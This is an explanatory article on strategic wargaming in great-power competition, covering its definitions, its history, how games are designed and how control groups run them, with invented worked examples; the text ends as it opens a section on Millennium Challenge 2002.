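# Tabletop wargames in the study of great-power competition and military AI

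## What a strategic wargame is and where it came from

A wargame models conflict or rivalry without using real forces, and its course depends on the decisions of people (or, lately, AI systems) playing the opposing sides. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and try out plans. At the strategic level, the players act as governments and top commanders and decide on war aims, alliances, budgets, escalation and the overall use of force. Since the mid-2010s, defence ministries, universities and research institutes have used such games to study a possible war over Taiwan, a Russian attack on the Baltic states, weapons that choose their own targets and a race to build advanced AI.

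The usual definition comes from Peter Perla, an American naval analyst. *An Introduction to Wargaming and Its Uses* (Perla and Barrett, 1985) defines a wargame as a game that involves no actual military forces and in which the flow of events both affects and depends on the decisions of players on opposing sides. The Naval Postgraduate School quotes the nearly identical definition in Perla's 1990 book. An older textbook for students at the US Naval War College, *Fundamentals of War Gaming* (McHugh, 1966), instead defines a war game as a simulation "of selected aspects of a conflict situation" that follows predetermined rules, data and procedures.

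McHugh's definition covers a computer simulation of a battle that runs without players. Perla's does not, and later writers have mostly followed Perla. Rubel's *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) calls it a common misconception that computer simulations are wargames, since a wargame needs human players. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) does not adopt NATO's official definition because it leaves out the players' decisions. A language model that reads the state of play and chooses a side's move is harder to classify. Rubel's definition excludes it, but Perla's 1990 definition does not say that a player must be human, though he and Barrett plainly assumed it.

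### One turn of an invented crisis

Suppose a defence ministry's planning staff wants to know how its government might react if a rival began stopping cargo ships bound for a small island ally. The planning staff is the sponsor, which asks the question, pays for the game and will use the results. It hires a designer, who turns the question into a scenario (the situation at the start), decides what the players may do and recruits six former officials and officers. Three of them form the Blue cell (a cell is a team that shares one role) and play the home government. The other three form the Red cell and play the rival's leadership in a separate room. A control group, also called the white cell, runs the game from a third room. In a small game, a single game master does all of the control group's work.

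The first turn covers three days. Each cell receives a page describing the world as its own intelligence services would see it. Red sends coastguard ships to inspect the freighters, publicly calls this customs enforcement, and moves missile units out of barracks as a precaution. Blue, which knows about the inspections only from a shipping company's complaint, orders a destroyer to escort two tankers and privately offers Red talks. Both cells write down their orders and their reasons.

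The control group compares the orders and sees that the destroyer and the coastguard will meet on the second day. It rules that the tankers get through, but a collision injures eleven Red sailors. It then writes two reports. Red learns of the injuries and of the offer of talks, which arrived after the collision. Blue learns of the collision and receives a satellite picture of missile launchers on the move, but no explanation of why they are moving. The teams then begin the second turn.

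Two teams created that situation through their own defensible choices, without a script and without knowing each other's reasons. Perla's definition requires this mutual dependence of events and decisions. This is what McHugh calls a closed game, in which each side gets only the information it would really have. In an open game everyone sees everything, which requires fewer rooms and staff. The control group can also introduce new information, called an inject, such as a leaked video of the collision. McHugh compared the control group's position to that of an impartial deity who sees and knows everything.

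### Simulations, exercises, discussions and game theory

If a program made all the choices in the two rooms by fixed rules, the result would be a computer simulation. McHugh's example is Carmonette, a program that simulated the same tank battle perhaps fifty times, varying the chance events, to produce a distribution of casualties for each side. The analysts then changed some characteristic of Blue's tanks, ran another series and compared the two distributions. Perla and Barrett stress that nobody can replay a wargame and change only the random numbers, because the players' choices will differ too. A simulation still depends on human judgement. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, an article on how the US Department of Defense analyses war, points out that analysts exercise that judgement beforehand, in place of the combatants, when they build the program and choose its inputs.

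A field exercise has human players, as a wargame does, but also uses real ships, aircraft and troops. Soldiers and civilians often call these exercises war games, but an exercise is limited to forces that exist, and a wargame is not. McHugh cites a 1914 magazine article observing that the US Army numbered thousands while the officers at its war college were playing wargames with hundreds of thousands.

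The line between wargames and tabletop exercises is less clear. In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials and talk through a scenario with a facilitator. They may all be on the same side, as when a ministry, a hospital and a fire service rehearse their response to a flood. But Perla and Barrett counted Navy staff officers who discussed moves and countermoves around a conference table as wargamers, and the Naval Postgraduate School describes seminar games whose rules are so loose that an umpire fills the gaps with common sense. Such games differ from discussions because somebody plays the opponent and the outcome of each round carries into the next. McHugh's test was whether the players were dealing with specific forces in a definite time and space or could get by on vague generalities. Rubel records that wargamers dismissively call events that fail this test BOGSATs, short for "a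 bunch of guys sitting around a table".

Game theory has a similar name and a different business. It is a branch of mathematics that works out the best course of action for a side whose result depends on what an opponent chooses. McHugh gives a small example in which Blue has three strategies and Red has two, and the numbers are Blue's gains:

| | Red strategy 1 | Red strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue strategy 1 | −20 | 20 |
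| Blue strategy 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Blue strategy 3 | 20 | −10 |

Blue's worst result is −20 under its first strategy, 5 under its second and −10 under its third. A cautious Blue therefore picks the second, which guarantees a gain of at least 5. McHugh then asked where the numbers come from, and what happens if Red has a third strategy that Blue has overlooked. The theory can't be used to answer these questions because it starts from a finished table. A wargame can help fill in the table. The Red players may do something for which Blue had no column, and the turns that follow give at least a rough idea of the numbers that belong there.

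### From the Prussian map to the Cold War cabinet

Wargames grew out of chess. In 1780 Helwig, master of pages at the court of Brunswick, devised a game on a board of 1,666 squares, tinted to show mountains, marshes and forests. Its pieces stood for whole battalions and moved by rules like those of chess, and a director supervised the players. In 1824 Lieutenant von Reisswitz, a Prussian artillery officer, broke from this model by transferring his father's terrain game to a map at about eight inches to the mile and turning it into a tool for studying operations. The Prussians called it *Kriegsspiel*, which means wargame.

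Reisswitz's rules gave troops realistic marching speeds and made messages take time to arrive. Only units that the enemy could see stood on the map. Each move represented two minutes, and dice helped to settle the losses. The game improved on earlier methods by tying results to military data and making ignorance of the enemy part of play, although McHugh notes that the early casualty rates seem to have come from theory and not from experience. Reisswitz gave the credit to the player who followed his plan best, even if that player had lost more pieces. The chief of the general staff, von Müffling, received the players coolly but warmed to the game as the operation unfolded, and then recommended it to the whole army as training for war.

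The games and their rules both grew. In 1848 players in Berlin fought out an entire war between Prussia and Austria, apparently the first strategic wargame. Prussia's victories in the wars of 1866 and 1870–71 led other armies to copy the game, while many German officers were losing patience with its tables. In 1875 Lieutenant Meckel, an instructor at Hanover, proposed freeing the umpire from some of the rules. A year later General von Verdy du Vernois published a version without rules, loss tables or dice, in which the umpire judged everything. Play became faster, and the umpire could now rule on situations that no table covered, which every later game about politics would need. In 1881 an American officer, Major C. W. Raymond, objected that such an umpire still follows rules, but ones he has made up himself and nobody has tested.

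In Britain, Major General Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France in 1905. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels, but in the game only 22 were running by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days. The British handbook credits the game with consequences ranging from new mobilisation plans to the Entente Cordiale with France, but Britain and France had already signed the Entente in 1904. The shipping result is a sounder example of what a game can add, because a plan that looked complete on paper failed when players had to carry it out day by day.

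The US Naval War College took up gaming after William McCarty Little, a retired lieutenant, lectured there in 1887. Little thought the method's power lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". Between the world wars, students at Newport repeatedly played a naval war with Japan, and the Navy connected these games with its large exercises at sea, the Fleet Problems. Umpires at sea borrowed the college's rules, and the college revised those rules using the measured accuracy of real air attacks. Rubel (2019), in *The Medium Is the Message*, adds that the games served both education and research, since the officers trying out new ideas would later command the fleet. In 1950 Admiral Nimitz told the college that nothing in the Pacific war had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. This was partly flattery, and people who replay a war in so many ways will eventually encounter most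 of its possible turns. His remark is better evidence that the games prepared officers than that any single game predicted the war.

Wargames began to include politics in the same decades. Between the wars, German officers played alongside politicians, businessmen and Propaganda Ministry officials. In Tokyo, the Total War Research Institute, founded in 1940, had players represent foreign powers as well as the army, navy and civilian interests within Japan, so a government was no longer treated as a single actor.

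After 1945 the American defence establishment relied on quantitative analysis. The Air Force set up the RAND research organisation to continue the work of scientists who had measured and modelled operations during the war. Hanley recounts that the Pentagon's buyers came to rely on computer models of whole campaigns when they argued for one weapon over another. Political gaming developed alongside this work, partly at RAND. In the mid-1950s two RAND social scientists, Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, had specialists play the governments of the countries they studied, while referees judged whether each move was plausible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also ran politico-military games, which McHugh's 1966 textbook covers. Players in these political games represented governments rather than military headquarters, and a move could be a threat, a concession or a message to an ally.

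By the early 1980s the Naval War College's Global War Game brought together hundreds of participants, including experts on Soviet politics and weapons scientists who otherwise seldom met. Perla and Barrett wrote that games of this size produce mostly narratives and little numerical data, and that hardly anyone repeats them under identical conditions. Wargaming declined elsewhere. The Ministry of Defence judges that Cold War wargames became formulaic and kept to narrow scenarios, with the US Navy among the few exceptions.

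### Great-power competition and the lack of precedents

Great-power competition is the rivalry among the United States, China and Russia. Most of it takes place short of war, in arms programmes, alliances, trade restrictions, cyber operations and pressure on smaller neighbours, but the possibility of war affects all of these. The rivalry is a main reason wargaming revived. After the Soviet Union fell, the US Navy spent a generation on global policing and support for wars ashore. Rubel describes how a "rising and contentious China" and a more hostile Russia turned its attention back to fighting for control of the sea. In May 2015 the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral James Winnefeld, called for a renewal of wargaming across the department. Two years later Britain's Vice Chief of the Defence Staff admitted that British forces had largely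 lost the habit of wargaming.

Nuclear-armed great powers have never fought a full-scale war with one another, so researchers have no record of how often such a war stays limited or which steps tend to make it escalate. McHugh faced the same problem with atomic warfare and answered that gaming "creates its own history of artificial wars".

Hanley's doctoral dissertation, which Rubel summarises, gives a more exact account, sorting problems by how much about them is unknown. An engineer designing a bridge knows nearly everything that matters. A crew hunting a submarine does not know where it is, but has statistics on where it is likely to be. A missile may hit or miss by chance, but tests can establish the odds. When two opponents choose independently, the result depends on both choices, and game theory can help if analysts know the payoffs. The problems with the most unknowns have what Hanley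 calls structural indeterminacy, where analysts do not know basic things such as how long the leaders will have to decide, what they believe and what they value.

A crisis between Washington and Beijing over Taiwan is surely a problem of that last sort. A computer model would need the leaders' beliefs and values as inputs. In a wargame, the players bring their own, and the control group can watch those beliefs and values change as the crisis goes on. Hanley calls the wargame a weakly structured tool for weakly structured problems, which implies that its results are conditional too. The players may also bring the wrong beliefs. McHugh had noticed that both sides in a typical game use the friendly side's planning methods, its tactics and even the value it places on human life, so a game between two nations easily becomes a competition between officers from the same nation.

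## Designing the game: question, scenario, players and rules

A designer cannot remove the structural indeterminacy that Hanley describes, but can choose which unknowns to fix as assumptions in the scenario, which to represent as numbers in the rules, and which to leave to the players. A game about Taiwan that opens with American ships already under fire may show something about how leaders conduct a war, but nothing about whether they would have entered it, because the designer made that choice for them.

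The US Army War College's *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook* (Markley, 2015) divides the work into seven phases, beginning about a hundred days before play. NATO's *Wargaming Handbook* has four phases (design, develop, execute, and analyse and report), adapted from the British Ministry of Defence's handbook. These military handbooks all follow much the same order. The team starts with the sponsor's problem, decides what information would help solve it, and only then chooses a type of game, a scenario and players.

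### The sponsor's question

Sponsors often have a topic but no question. NATO advises the team not to proceed until it has worked out a problem statement with the sponsor, even if the sponsor only wants a demonstration. A footnote gives a possible statement for that case: "Not enough leaders in NATO understand the value of wargaming!"

Markley starts with a problem, then sets a purpose, objectives and research questions. His example is a game about Afghanistan as American troops withdrew in 2014. The problem was that nobody understood well what interests the United States and Afghanistan's neighbours would have there after the withdrawal, and the purpose was to inform American policy. The three research questions were what interests the United States has in and around Afghanistan, whether each is vital, important or peripheral, and which policies would serve them, given what the neighbours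 want.

A panel of experts could answer the first two questions through discussion. Only the third calls for a wargame, because the neighbours may respond to an American policy in ways that change the policy's value. A quick way to tell whether a question needs a wargame is to ask whether an opponent's move could change the answer.

NATO also recommends no more than three or four objectives for one game. A sponsor with more should drop some or pay for a second game. At the same meeting, the sponsor and the team agree on what the game will produce and who will use it. This affects the record-keeping, because if analysts want to feed the players' decisions into a computer simulation, somebody has to record them in enough detail for a program to use.

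Besides choosing the question, sponsors may insist on a secret setting, forbid part of the topic or restrict who can play. Markley mentions asking the sponsor to write the scenario, so that the sponsor is responsible if it is unrealistic. This protects the team, but a sponsor who writes the scenario and picks the players also strongly influences the game's results.

### Discovery, testing and teaching

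Markley's lead analyst writes an analytical plan before anyone chooses the type of game. The plan lists what to collect, when to collect it and how to analyse it, and it may include surveys before, during or after play. It focuses more on why the players decided as they did than on how the scenario turned out, since the outcome also depends on the control group's rulings. In the invented crisis over the island, knowing why Blue escorted the tankers would be more useful than knowing that they got through. Blue may have feared for its fuel supply, felt bound by a promise to the island or worried about the next day's press coverage, and each motive would lead to different behaviour in another crisis.

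The question then shapes the game. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), the game designer Elizabeth Bartels gives sponsors a rule of thumb that broad, open questions tend to produce areas for further analysis, while focused questions tend to produce specific hypotheses. For example, one play of a game built on the broad question "How might our government react to the inspections?" might reveal that no official in the Blue cell knew who had the authority to offer talks. That is evidence that the gap can occur and should be investigated, but not of how often it would occur.

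A focused question would be whether Blue still sends the destroyer if Red announces its inspections a week in advance. The designers can write a base case, which uses the assumptions they think most likely, and an excursion, which changes one or more of them. If teams escort the tankers in the base case and hold back in the excursion, the sponsor has a hypothesis about the effect of warning. A handful of plays cannot confirm it, because different people made the two sets of choices.

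Sponsors often want to test a plan. NATO includes games that assess plans among its analytic wargames, but warns that a wargame cannot validate anything by itself. When a plan fails in play, the staff learn one way it can fail and can check whether the same weakness exists outside the game, as the British Admiralty could after Grierson's players took 34 days to cross the Channel. A plan that succeeds might still have lost to a cleverer Red team. NATO therefore prefers to put games early in a series of studies, when finding an unexpected problem is still useful, rather than at the end as a final approval.

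Some questions are better suited to other methods. Another article in War on the Rocks, by a designer of national security games, warns sponsors not to expect a credible prediction of a new weapon's performance or a detailed estimate of its cost. If a missile hits seven times in ten during play, that is because someone set the rate beforehand. The article recommends planning from the start how the game will connect with models and exercises, which yield different kinds of evidence.

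An educational game is meant to change its players. NATO calls this learning through decisions, as opposed to learning from them. Instructors judge the game by what students can do afterwards that they could not do before, and may accept an unrealistic simplification if it makes the lesson clearer. Most games involve both kinds of learning, which becomes a problem when a sponsor treats a classroom result as a finding about the world.

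Markley's list of formats is broader than Perla's definition of a wargame, which requires that players' choices can change what the enemy does. The list includes tabletop exercises and workshops, in which experts discuss a problem and produce something like a framework. In an alternative futures game, players receive two or more plausible futures and look for signs that one of them is approaching. A one-sided game has no opposing players. The control group supplies the opposition through injects that it wrote in advance, so Blue's choices cannot change what the enemy does. In what Markley calls a one-and-a-half-sided game, the control group writes its injects during play, in response to the issues that the players raise, so Blue's choices have some effect on the enemy. In two-sided and multi-sided games, opposing players can respond fully to each other's choices, but these games need more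 people and more complicated rules.

### The scenario

The scenario describes where the players are and what has just happened. Designers often write it backwards, starting with the crisis that the sponsor wants to study and then inventing enough background to make it believable. They can instead start from present trends and ask which crises might plausibly grow out of them. Writing backwards guarantees that the players reach the subject on the first morning, but the crisis may depend on a chain of unlikely events, and the players' behaviour in it is no evidence of whether it would ever happen.

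A few lines of background can change a game considerably. In the island crisis, the designer must say whether the home government has a defence treaty with the island, because without one Blue's players may debate whether to help rather than how. The designer must also choose the opening day. If missile units have already left their barracks when play begins, nobody will learn whether this Red team would have moved them.

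NATO recommends giving players only enough detail to feel informed, because an overloaded player loses sight of the game's purpose. It adds that trying to make a game "realistic" can ruin it completely, since participants begin to argue about the details and forget that they are there to make decisions. A twenty-page history of the island's shipping law, for example, would probably lead players to discuss shipping law instead of making decisions.

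### Roles, moves and test plays

A role sheet states whom a cell represents, what it wants, what it knows and what it may not do. NATO advises designers to give players their goals and victory conditions unless the sponsor wants to learn what goals the players would set themselves. In the island crisis, Red's sheet might instruct it to get the island to accept its customs rules within six months, avoid war with the island's ally, and not appear to back down before the party congress in the autumn. Without the last instruction, Red could withdraw its coastguard ships after the collision and lose nothing. The instruction gives Red a reason to stay that Blue doesn't know about.

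NATO's writers also prefer names like "Country X" to colours, because one Red cell can easily hide several opponents with different aims. They recognise that the control group often restricts the opposing team to keep the game on its subject. A Red cell ordered to escalate on the second day gives Blue useful practice, but its escalation is not evidence of how the country it represents would behave. A sponsor who wants to learn about the adversary should restrict Blue instead.

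Markley's project managers choose the number and mix of players according to the knowledge each role needs. They can draw on the foreign officers studying at the War College, as many as 80 in a year. NATO holds that a game is only as good as its participants, and doubts that uninformed players produce fresh insights. Its definition of a wargame also requires human players, so it would treat a game between language models as computer analysis.

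NATO reports that some qualified players are so afraid of making the wrong choice in front of others that they make none. Its handbook calls for a "safe-to-fail" environment. At the War College, nobody may attribute a remark to the person who made it unless the sponsor rules otherwise.

Next the designer decides how much freedom each move allows. Free written orders let players invent moves the designer never considered, but different teams' orders may be hard to compare. A menu or a hand of cards makes comparison easy and play fast, but limits players to the options provided. NATO adds that players need some source of friction, such as an active opponent, missing information, negotiations with other teams or competition for scarce resources. Without friction, they would do what they found comfortable.

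A developer then runs several test plays and fixes any problems. Players may misread a rule, run out of time or discover a move that always wins. The analysts also find out whether their notes would answer the research questions. According to NATO, the designer and the developer are the same person in most organisations. That person knows what every rule was meant to do, so test players who did not help write the rules are more likely to find a loophole. Markley makes rehearsal a separate phase, which also uncovers practical problems with rooms, equipment and support.

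### Years in place of days

These steps suit a crisis that lasts a week. Competition between great powers lasts for decades, and most of its decisions are about budgets, bases and alliances. A government that orders a submarine today may receive it after two elections. If a game ends before the submarine arrives, a sensible player will not order one, and the sponsor might wrongly conclude that leaders are short-sighted, when the player was responding to the game's length.

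Reliable numbers are also scarce. Reisswitz could measure how fast infantry marched, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much a naval visit strengthens an alliance or how much influence a loan buys. A designer who wants to include such things has to invent a scale, and with it an exchange rate between them. If a naval visit earns one point of influence and a trade agreement earns three, players will soon give up three visits for one agreement.

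Seminar games avoid invented numbers by letting participants talk, but this makes their results hard to compare, a speaker named Huxley told Defence Connect, an Australian defence news site. He said strategists usually rely on seminars that use a scenario to start a conversation, but the choices players see in them are "wildly different, depending on their background". A former ambassador and a former admiral may consider different options when given the same facts. Written rules give everyone the same options and costs, but NATO's writers caution that trying to get numerical results from a wargame can distract from the players' decisions.

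The aims differ as well. Unlike a country trying to win a war, one that benefits from the present order succeeds when little changes. Its player may spend five turns preventing a rival's gains and have little visible progress, while the rival needs only one success. Giving both players the same victory conditions would misrepresent at least one of them.

### Hedgemony: a defence budget as a board game

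With *Hedgemony* (2020), RAND tried to write rules for this slower kind of rivalry. The game grew out of RAND's work on the 2018 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's statement of its priorities, according to The Washington Times (2020). RAND put it on public sale in September 2020 for 250 dollars, and it was the first wargame RAND had sold outside the government. It is mainly used to teach defence officials how a choice of strategy affects the size, location and capabilities of the armed forces.

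The game has six roles: the United States, the European Union and NATO (one player), China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Each player receives national objectives, a set of military forces with defined strengths, and a pool of resources that the game renews at intervals. One of the designers says the American player defends the status quo, so the opposing players usually choose where the trouble starts.

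*Hedgemony*, the Pacific Council's announcement of a session with two of the game's main designers, Michael Linick and John Yurchak, lists four things that compete for the Pentagon's resources. These are force size (the number of units), posture (where they are stationed), readiness (whether they could fight now) and modernisation (whether their equipment will still be good enough later).

Players begin by outlining a strategy, and must then allocate money and forces as events occur. An instructor can compare a team's plan with its accounts to see where it changed course, for example if it said it would concentrate on China but then spent three turns reinforcing the Middle East. One designer points out that the game's budget rises and falls from year to year, as real budgets do, so a plan that assumes steady growth will eventually run into a shortfall.

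Much of the action comes through cards. The control group brings in countries and armed groups that have no player, intervenes in events and helps settle outcomes. In *A Think Tank Just Created a Board Game That's Like 'Risk'*, an article on Military.com, Michael Spirtas, another designer, speaks of five years of defence planning in four hours. That leaves 48 minutes for all six players to act in each year of planning, so nobody can study a problem as a ministry would. The players have to rely on their strategy, which is presumably part of the lesson.

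The designers achieved this clarity by leaving things out. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan have no seats and can enter only through the control group, although an American plan for a war with China would depend on several of them. One European player speaks for some thirty governments, so the game does not play out the bargaining among them that precedes most NATO decisions. All four competing items are matters for a defence department, but much of the rivalry with China concerns trade and technology, which a secretary of defence does not control. These omissions matter little when *Hedgemony* is used as a classroom exercise on defence planning, but as a model of great-power competition it covers only the part that the Pentagon funds.

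### One year with invented prices

An example with invented numbers, not RAND's, shows how a resource rule affects what players do. Blue has 12 units and receives 20 points for the year. Keeping a unit ready takes 1 point, and an unready unit can't go anywhere. Stationing a unit abroad takes 1 more, and modernising one takes 2. Blue's declared strategy is to modernise every unit before the end of the decade. Then Russia moves troops towards a neighbour, and the European player asks for three American units.

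| | Keep to the strategy | Reinforce Europe | Reinforce Europe, cut readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units kept ready | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Units sent to Europe | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Units modernised | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Points spent | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Ready units left for another crisis | 12 | 9 | 5 |

The right-hand column looks like the best option. Blue helps its ally, modernises as fast as it had planned, and gives up only the readiness of four units that it does not need this year. But North Korea's player can also see which units are unready. If a crisis in Korea calls for six units, Blue has only five it can send. Because unready units cannot move, Blue has to predict what its opponents will do when it decides how many units to keep ready. Players who get this wrong once tend to remember why readiness matters.

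The lesson depends on the prices. If stationing a unit abroad cost nothing, Blue could send three units, keep all twelve ready and still modernise four, so there would be no dilemma. At 3 points per unit, sending three while keeping twelve ready would cost 21 points, one more than Blue has. Leaving one unit unready would cut the total to exactly 20, with nothing left for modernisation. Players in that last version would give up modernisation mostly because of the price of 3, but an analyst who watched no other version might report that commitments in Europe crowd out modernisation.

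Even a minor rule, such as whether players may save unspent points, can change the result. In the middle column, Blue has a point left over. If it makes the same choice for five years, it modernises all twelve units when it may save unspent points, but only ten when they expire each year. The designer can run test plays at several prices to see which results survive such changes. Findings that depend on the price of fuel or maintenance have some support, because designers can base a reasonable price on real budgets. Findings that depend on the price of an ally's confidence have much less.

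### Pressure short of war in the Balkans

*Gaming Gray Zone Tactics* describes a narrower RAND game, which Wasser, Oberholtzer and their colleagues developed for the US Army. In this card game about influence, Russia competes with a European team and an American team in the Balkans. "Gray zone" refers to hostile activity below the threshold of open war, such as propaganda, covert payments to politicians or cyberattacks. The Russian player tries to expand Moscow's influence and weaken NATO's unity, while the two Western teams try to protect their allies without provoking a war.

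Like *Hedgemony*, this is a structured game in which the players work within common rules, but its regional scale makes it better suited to some questions. Three teams contest the Balkans, which a global game has to treat as one trouble spot among many, and the unity of the alliance is one of the things at stake. The game is less useful for asking what the United States should give up elsewhere to support its efforts in the region.

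The hardest thing to write into any game of this kind is the point at which pressure becomes war. If the rules state it openly, say as ten points of provocation, a competent Russian player will go to nine every time, and the sponsor will see a Russia that is bold and perfectly controlled. If the threshold is hidden, or a die decides it, the same player will probably stop earlier, perhaps at five or six. Real governments don't know exactly where the line is, which is an argument for hiding it. But the designer still has to decide where to put it, and that choice affects how cautious Russia appears to be. The few armed conflicts between nuclear powers, such as the Soviet–Chinese border fighting of 1969 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999, offer little guidance for a crisis in the Balkans.

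## The game master: who runs the game and how a turn passes

If a designer hides the line between pressure and war, a control group outside the teams has to know where it lies and tell the players when they have crossed it. The players learn almost everything about the game's world from this group, so it can change the course of play more easily than any team can.

### What the control group does

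The control group decides what each cell knows. In *Wargaming Strategic Linkage*, a study for the US Naval War College, Perla and Markowitz (2009) write that each side should get the information it is "entitled" to, with realistic delays and mistakes. For example, two warships that pass within 500 yards of each other in clear weather would notice each other, so the control group has to tell both players at once. But a spy's report might arrive a week late and be wrong.

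The control group also collects the moves, decides their outcomes using the methods described in the next section, and plays every actor that has no cell. In the island crisis, these actors include the island's government, the home country's parliament, the shipping insurers and the press. If nobody plays the parliament, players never have to deal with it refusing to fund their plans.

The timing of an inject affects what analysts can learn from it. Suppose the control group wants to release a leaked video of the collision. If Blue sees it at the start of a turn, the players can build their plan around it. If it arrives five minutes before orders are due, the analysts learn whether bad publicity can overturn an existing plan. Either timing is reasonable, but two plays are hard to compare if the video came early in one and late in the other.

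The control group also decides how quickly game time passes, and a careless jump can ruin a game. Perla and Markowitz retell a story from Major General Link of the US Air Force, who once ended a day of play by ordering aircraft to keep bombing the enemy in certain places. Overnight the controllers moved the game forward several weeks, during which the enemy changed its route towards the friendly capital. When Link asked what his aircraft had been doing, the controllers said the aircraft had kept bombing the empty positions, as he had ordered.

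Finally, someone has to record what the players say and do. The Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook*, edited by Burns, lists separate duties for a game director, an adjudicator, cell facilitators and data collectors. When one game master does all of these jobs, note-taking probably suffers first.

### The second turn of the island crisis

Information gets lost or added at nearly every step of a turn. In the invented crisis, Blue starts its second turn with a satellite picture of Red's missile launchers on the move, and asks whether they are loaded. Nobody has decided, since Red only ordered the units out of barracks as a precaution. The control group could ask Red, but the question would reveal that somebody is watching. It decides that the launchers are loaded, which no player chose, and tells Blue that the picture is unclear.

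Blue then argues for forty minutes. One player wants to recall the destroyer, and the other two want to send a second one, because they fear looking weak after the collision. They agree to keep the first ship with the tankers and hold another a day's sailing away. Their written order is two lines long. If no one in the room takes notes, an analyst who reads the order will think that Blue never considered withdrawal.

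Blue orders its destroyer to "stay close" to the tankers, and the control group has to turn this into a distance on the map. Red's coastguard can get between the ships at ten miles but not at two. The control group's reading of "close" therefore decides whether there is another collision, and Blue's players may never find out that it did.

Meanwhile Red demands the tankers' cargo papers from the island. A member of the control group, playing the island's government, refuses within ten minutes, although a real cabinet might have argued for two days. The refusal may be realistic, but it also keeps the crisis from ending before lunch, and a controller who knows the timetable can't easily tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

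If Red sends half its launchers back to barracks to signal restraint, the control group may rule that no satellite passed overhead and leave the move out of Blue's next briefing. Red then believes it has made a gesture, but Blue doesn't know about it. Governments do miss each other's signals, so this may be the most valuable event of the day. But the briefing would look the same if the person writing it had forgotten to include the move. Analysts can tell the difference only if the control group recorded its reasons.

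### One referee, one table, several rooms or none

A game with one game master and two teams needs little more than a day of that person's time and a second room. It suits early exploration because a good game master can respond to almost any move within minutes. But the same person plays the island's president, the insurers and the press, so they all think alike. If the game master believes Red always backs down under pressure, the game will tend to confirm that belief. The game master also cannot listen to both teams at once, and so misses part of each team's discussion.

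A game with a single team and a facilitator is easier to repeat. In the Hoover Institution's *Facilitator Game Overview*, the players form the cabinet of a country called Our State, choose their own roles and respond to a crisis with Other State. The facilitator gives out injects and mostly reads from a script, so that every group has a similar experience. In games about advanced AI, RAND has also used a single team to simulate the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on security. With one facilitator at each table, many groups can play the same crisis, and analysts can compare their choices.

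Because no player controls Other State, Our State's mistakes go unexploited, and the players may become overconfident in a plan that nobody tried to defeat. A facilitator who departs from the script to help a struggling group also spoils the comparison with other groups.

Separate rooms with a central control group, as in the island crisis, let each side misjudge the other while observers follow the reasoning of both. They also need far more staff. In the busiest years of its Global War Game, which ran annually from 1979 to 2001, the Naval War College used a hundred or more controllers and facilitators, most of them serving officers. A large control group also makes errors. One controller may tell Blue that a port is open while another tells Red that it is closed, and if a message waits an hour in the control room, the other team may mistake the delay for deliberate silence.

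Many board games have no game master, so the players apply printed rules and check each other. In *Jutland*, a 1967 game about the First World War at sea, players move fleets around the North Sea in turns of several hours. When fleets meet, the players fight with individual ships in turns of a few minutes until the next fleet turn is due. Once people know the rules, such a game costs almost nothing to repeat, and no referee can favour a side during play. But nobody can rule on an idea the designer didn't anticipate. In a board game about the island crisis, Blue could not offer Red a joint inspection unless the rules provided for one. Two players can also misread a rule in the same way throughout a game without noticing.

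### Linking presidents to admirals

*Jutland* lets the same two people command at both scales. In a linked game, different people play the political leaders and the commanders below them. Commanders at the operational level, which lies between strategy and individual battles, decide where and when to fight so that the battles serve the government's aims. When the Naval War College revived its Global War Game in 2008, it wanted to combine strategic and operational play but had fewer officers to run the game. It asked CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, for a cheaper design.

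The main difficulty is time. A president may change the direction of a war once a month, while a ship's captain may have seconds to decide. In their CNA study, Perla and Markowitz give the example of a game with three strategic decisions thirty days apart, which covers ninety days of war. If each day of fighting takes an hour to play, the game lasts ninety hours. Hiring more staff can make this worse, because more people have to coordinate.

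Putting everybody on one clock causes other problems. Suppose a regional commander plans an attack with two aircraft carriers while the national leaders debate whether to move one elsewhere. If they decide to move it and the commander finds out late, the control group can either judge the attack with one carrier, which will infuriate the players, or cancel the orders and delay the game.

One alternative is to play two separate games. The senior players can go first and set the aims and the rules on using force, and the commanders then play within those limits. This takes less of the senior players' time, but they have usually left by the time a commander asks to change a rule. The control group then answers for them, and Perla and Markowitz observe that it tends to give whatever answer moves the game in the direction it wants.

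The lower-level game can also come first, so its results are ready when the senior players need them. Before about a dozen senior officials arrived for a 1995 conference on humanitarian emergencies, CNA's staff informally worked out the consequences of several broad policies. The officials chose something close to one of those policies, so the staff could move the story forward by several months with few changes. If the officials had chosen something unexpected, they would have had to wait or accept consequences the staff made up on the spot.

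For the new Global War Game, CNA recommended combining strategic, operational and tactical play in one game. In its design, the strategic players set objectives and pass them down using the same kinds of orders that real headquarters use. The operational players turn the objectives into plans and give orders to the tactical players, who sit with the "pucksters", the staff who move forces in the game's model. Each team plans in private and discusses results in the open. Players report the fighting back up their chain of command, and the control group steps in only in exceptional cases.

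CNA borrowed part of this design from Marine Corps wargamers, who put the lowest-level players in the control group. Players from both sides worked together to prepare the events that the higher-level plans were likely to cause. In the Global games of 2000 and 2001, a long whiteboard or paper display showed the coming events, and this group had to stay at least two days ahead of the commanders above it. The arrangement needs fewer staff and gives players some influence over rulings that the control group would otherwise make alone. But people who have spent a day preparing a battle have a reason to want it to happen, and may be slow to accept an order that cancels it.

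### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US military's Millennium Challenge 2002 is the standard example of the danger in a control group's power. The Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the American services to fight together, ran it in July and August 2002 at a cost of about 250 million dollars. According to the U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, over 13,500 service members took part, and the purpose was to assess rapid decisive operations, a concept for defeating an enemy quickly. The event combined simulated fighting with real troops, ships and aircraft, so under Perla's definition it was a wargame tied to a field exercise. Much of the trouble came from combining the two.

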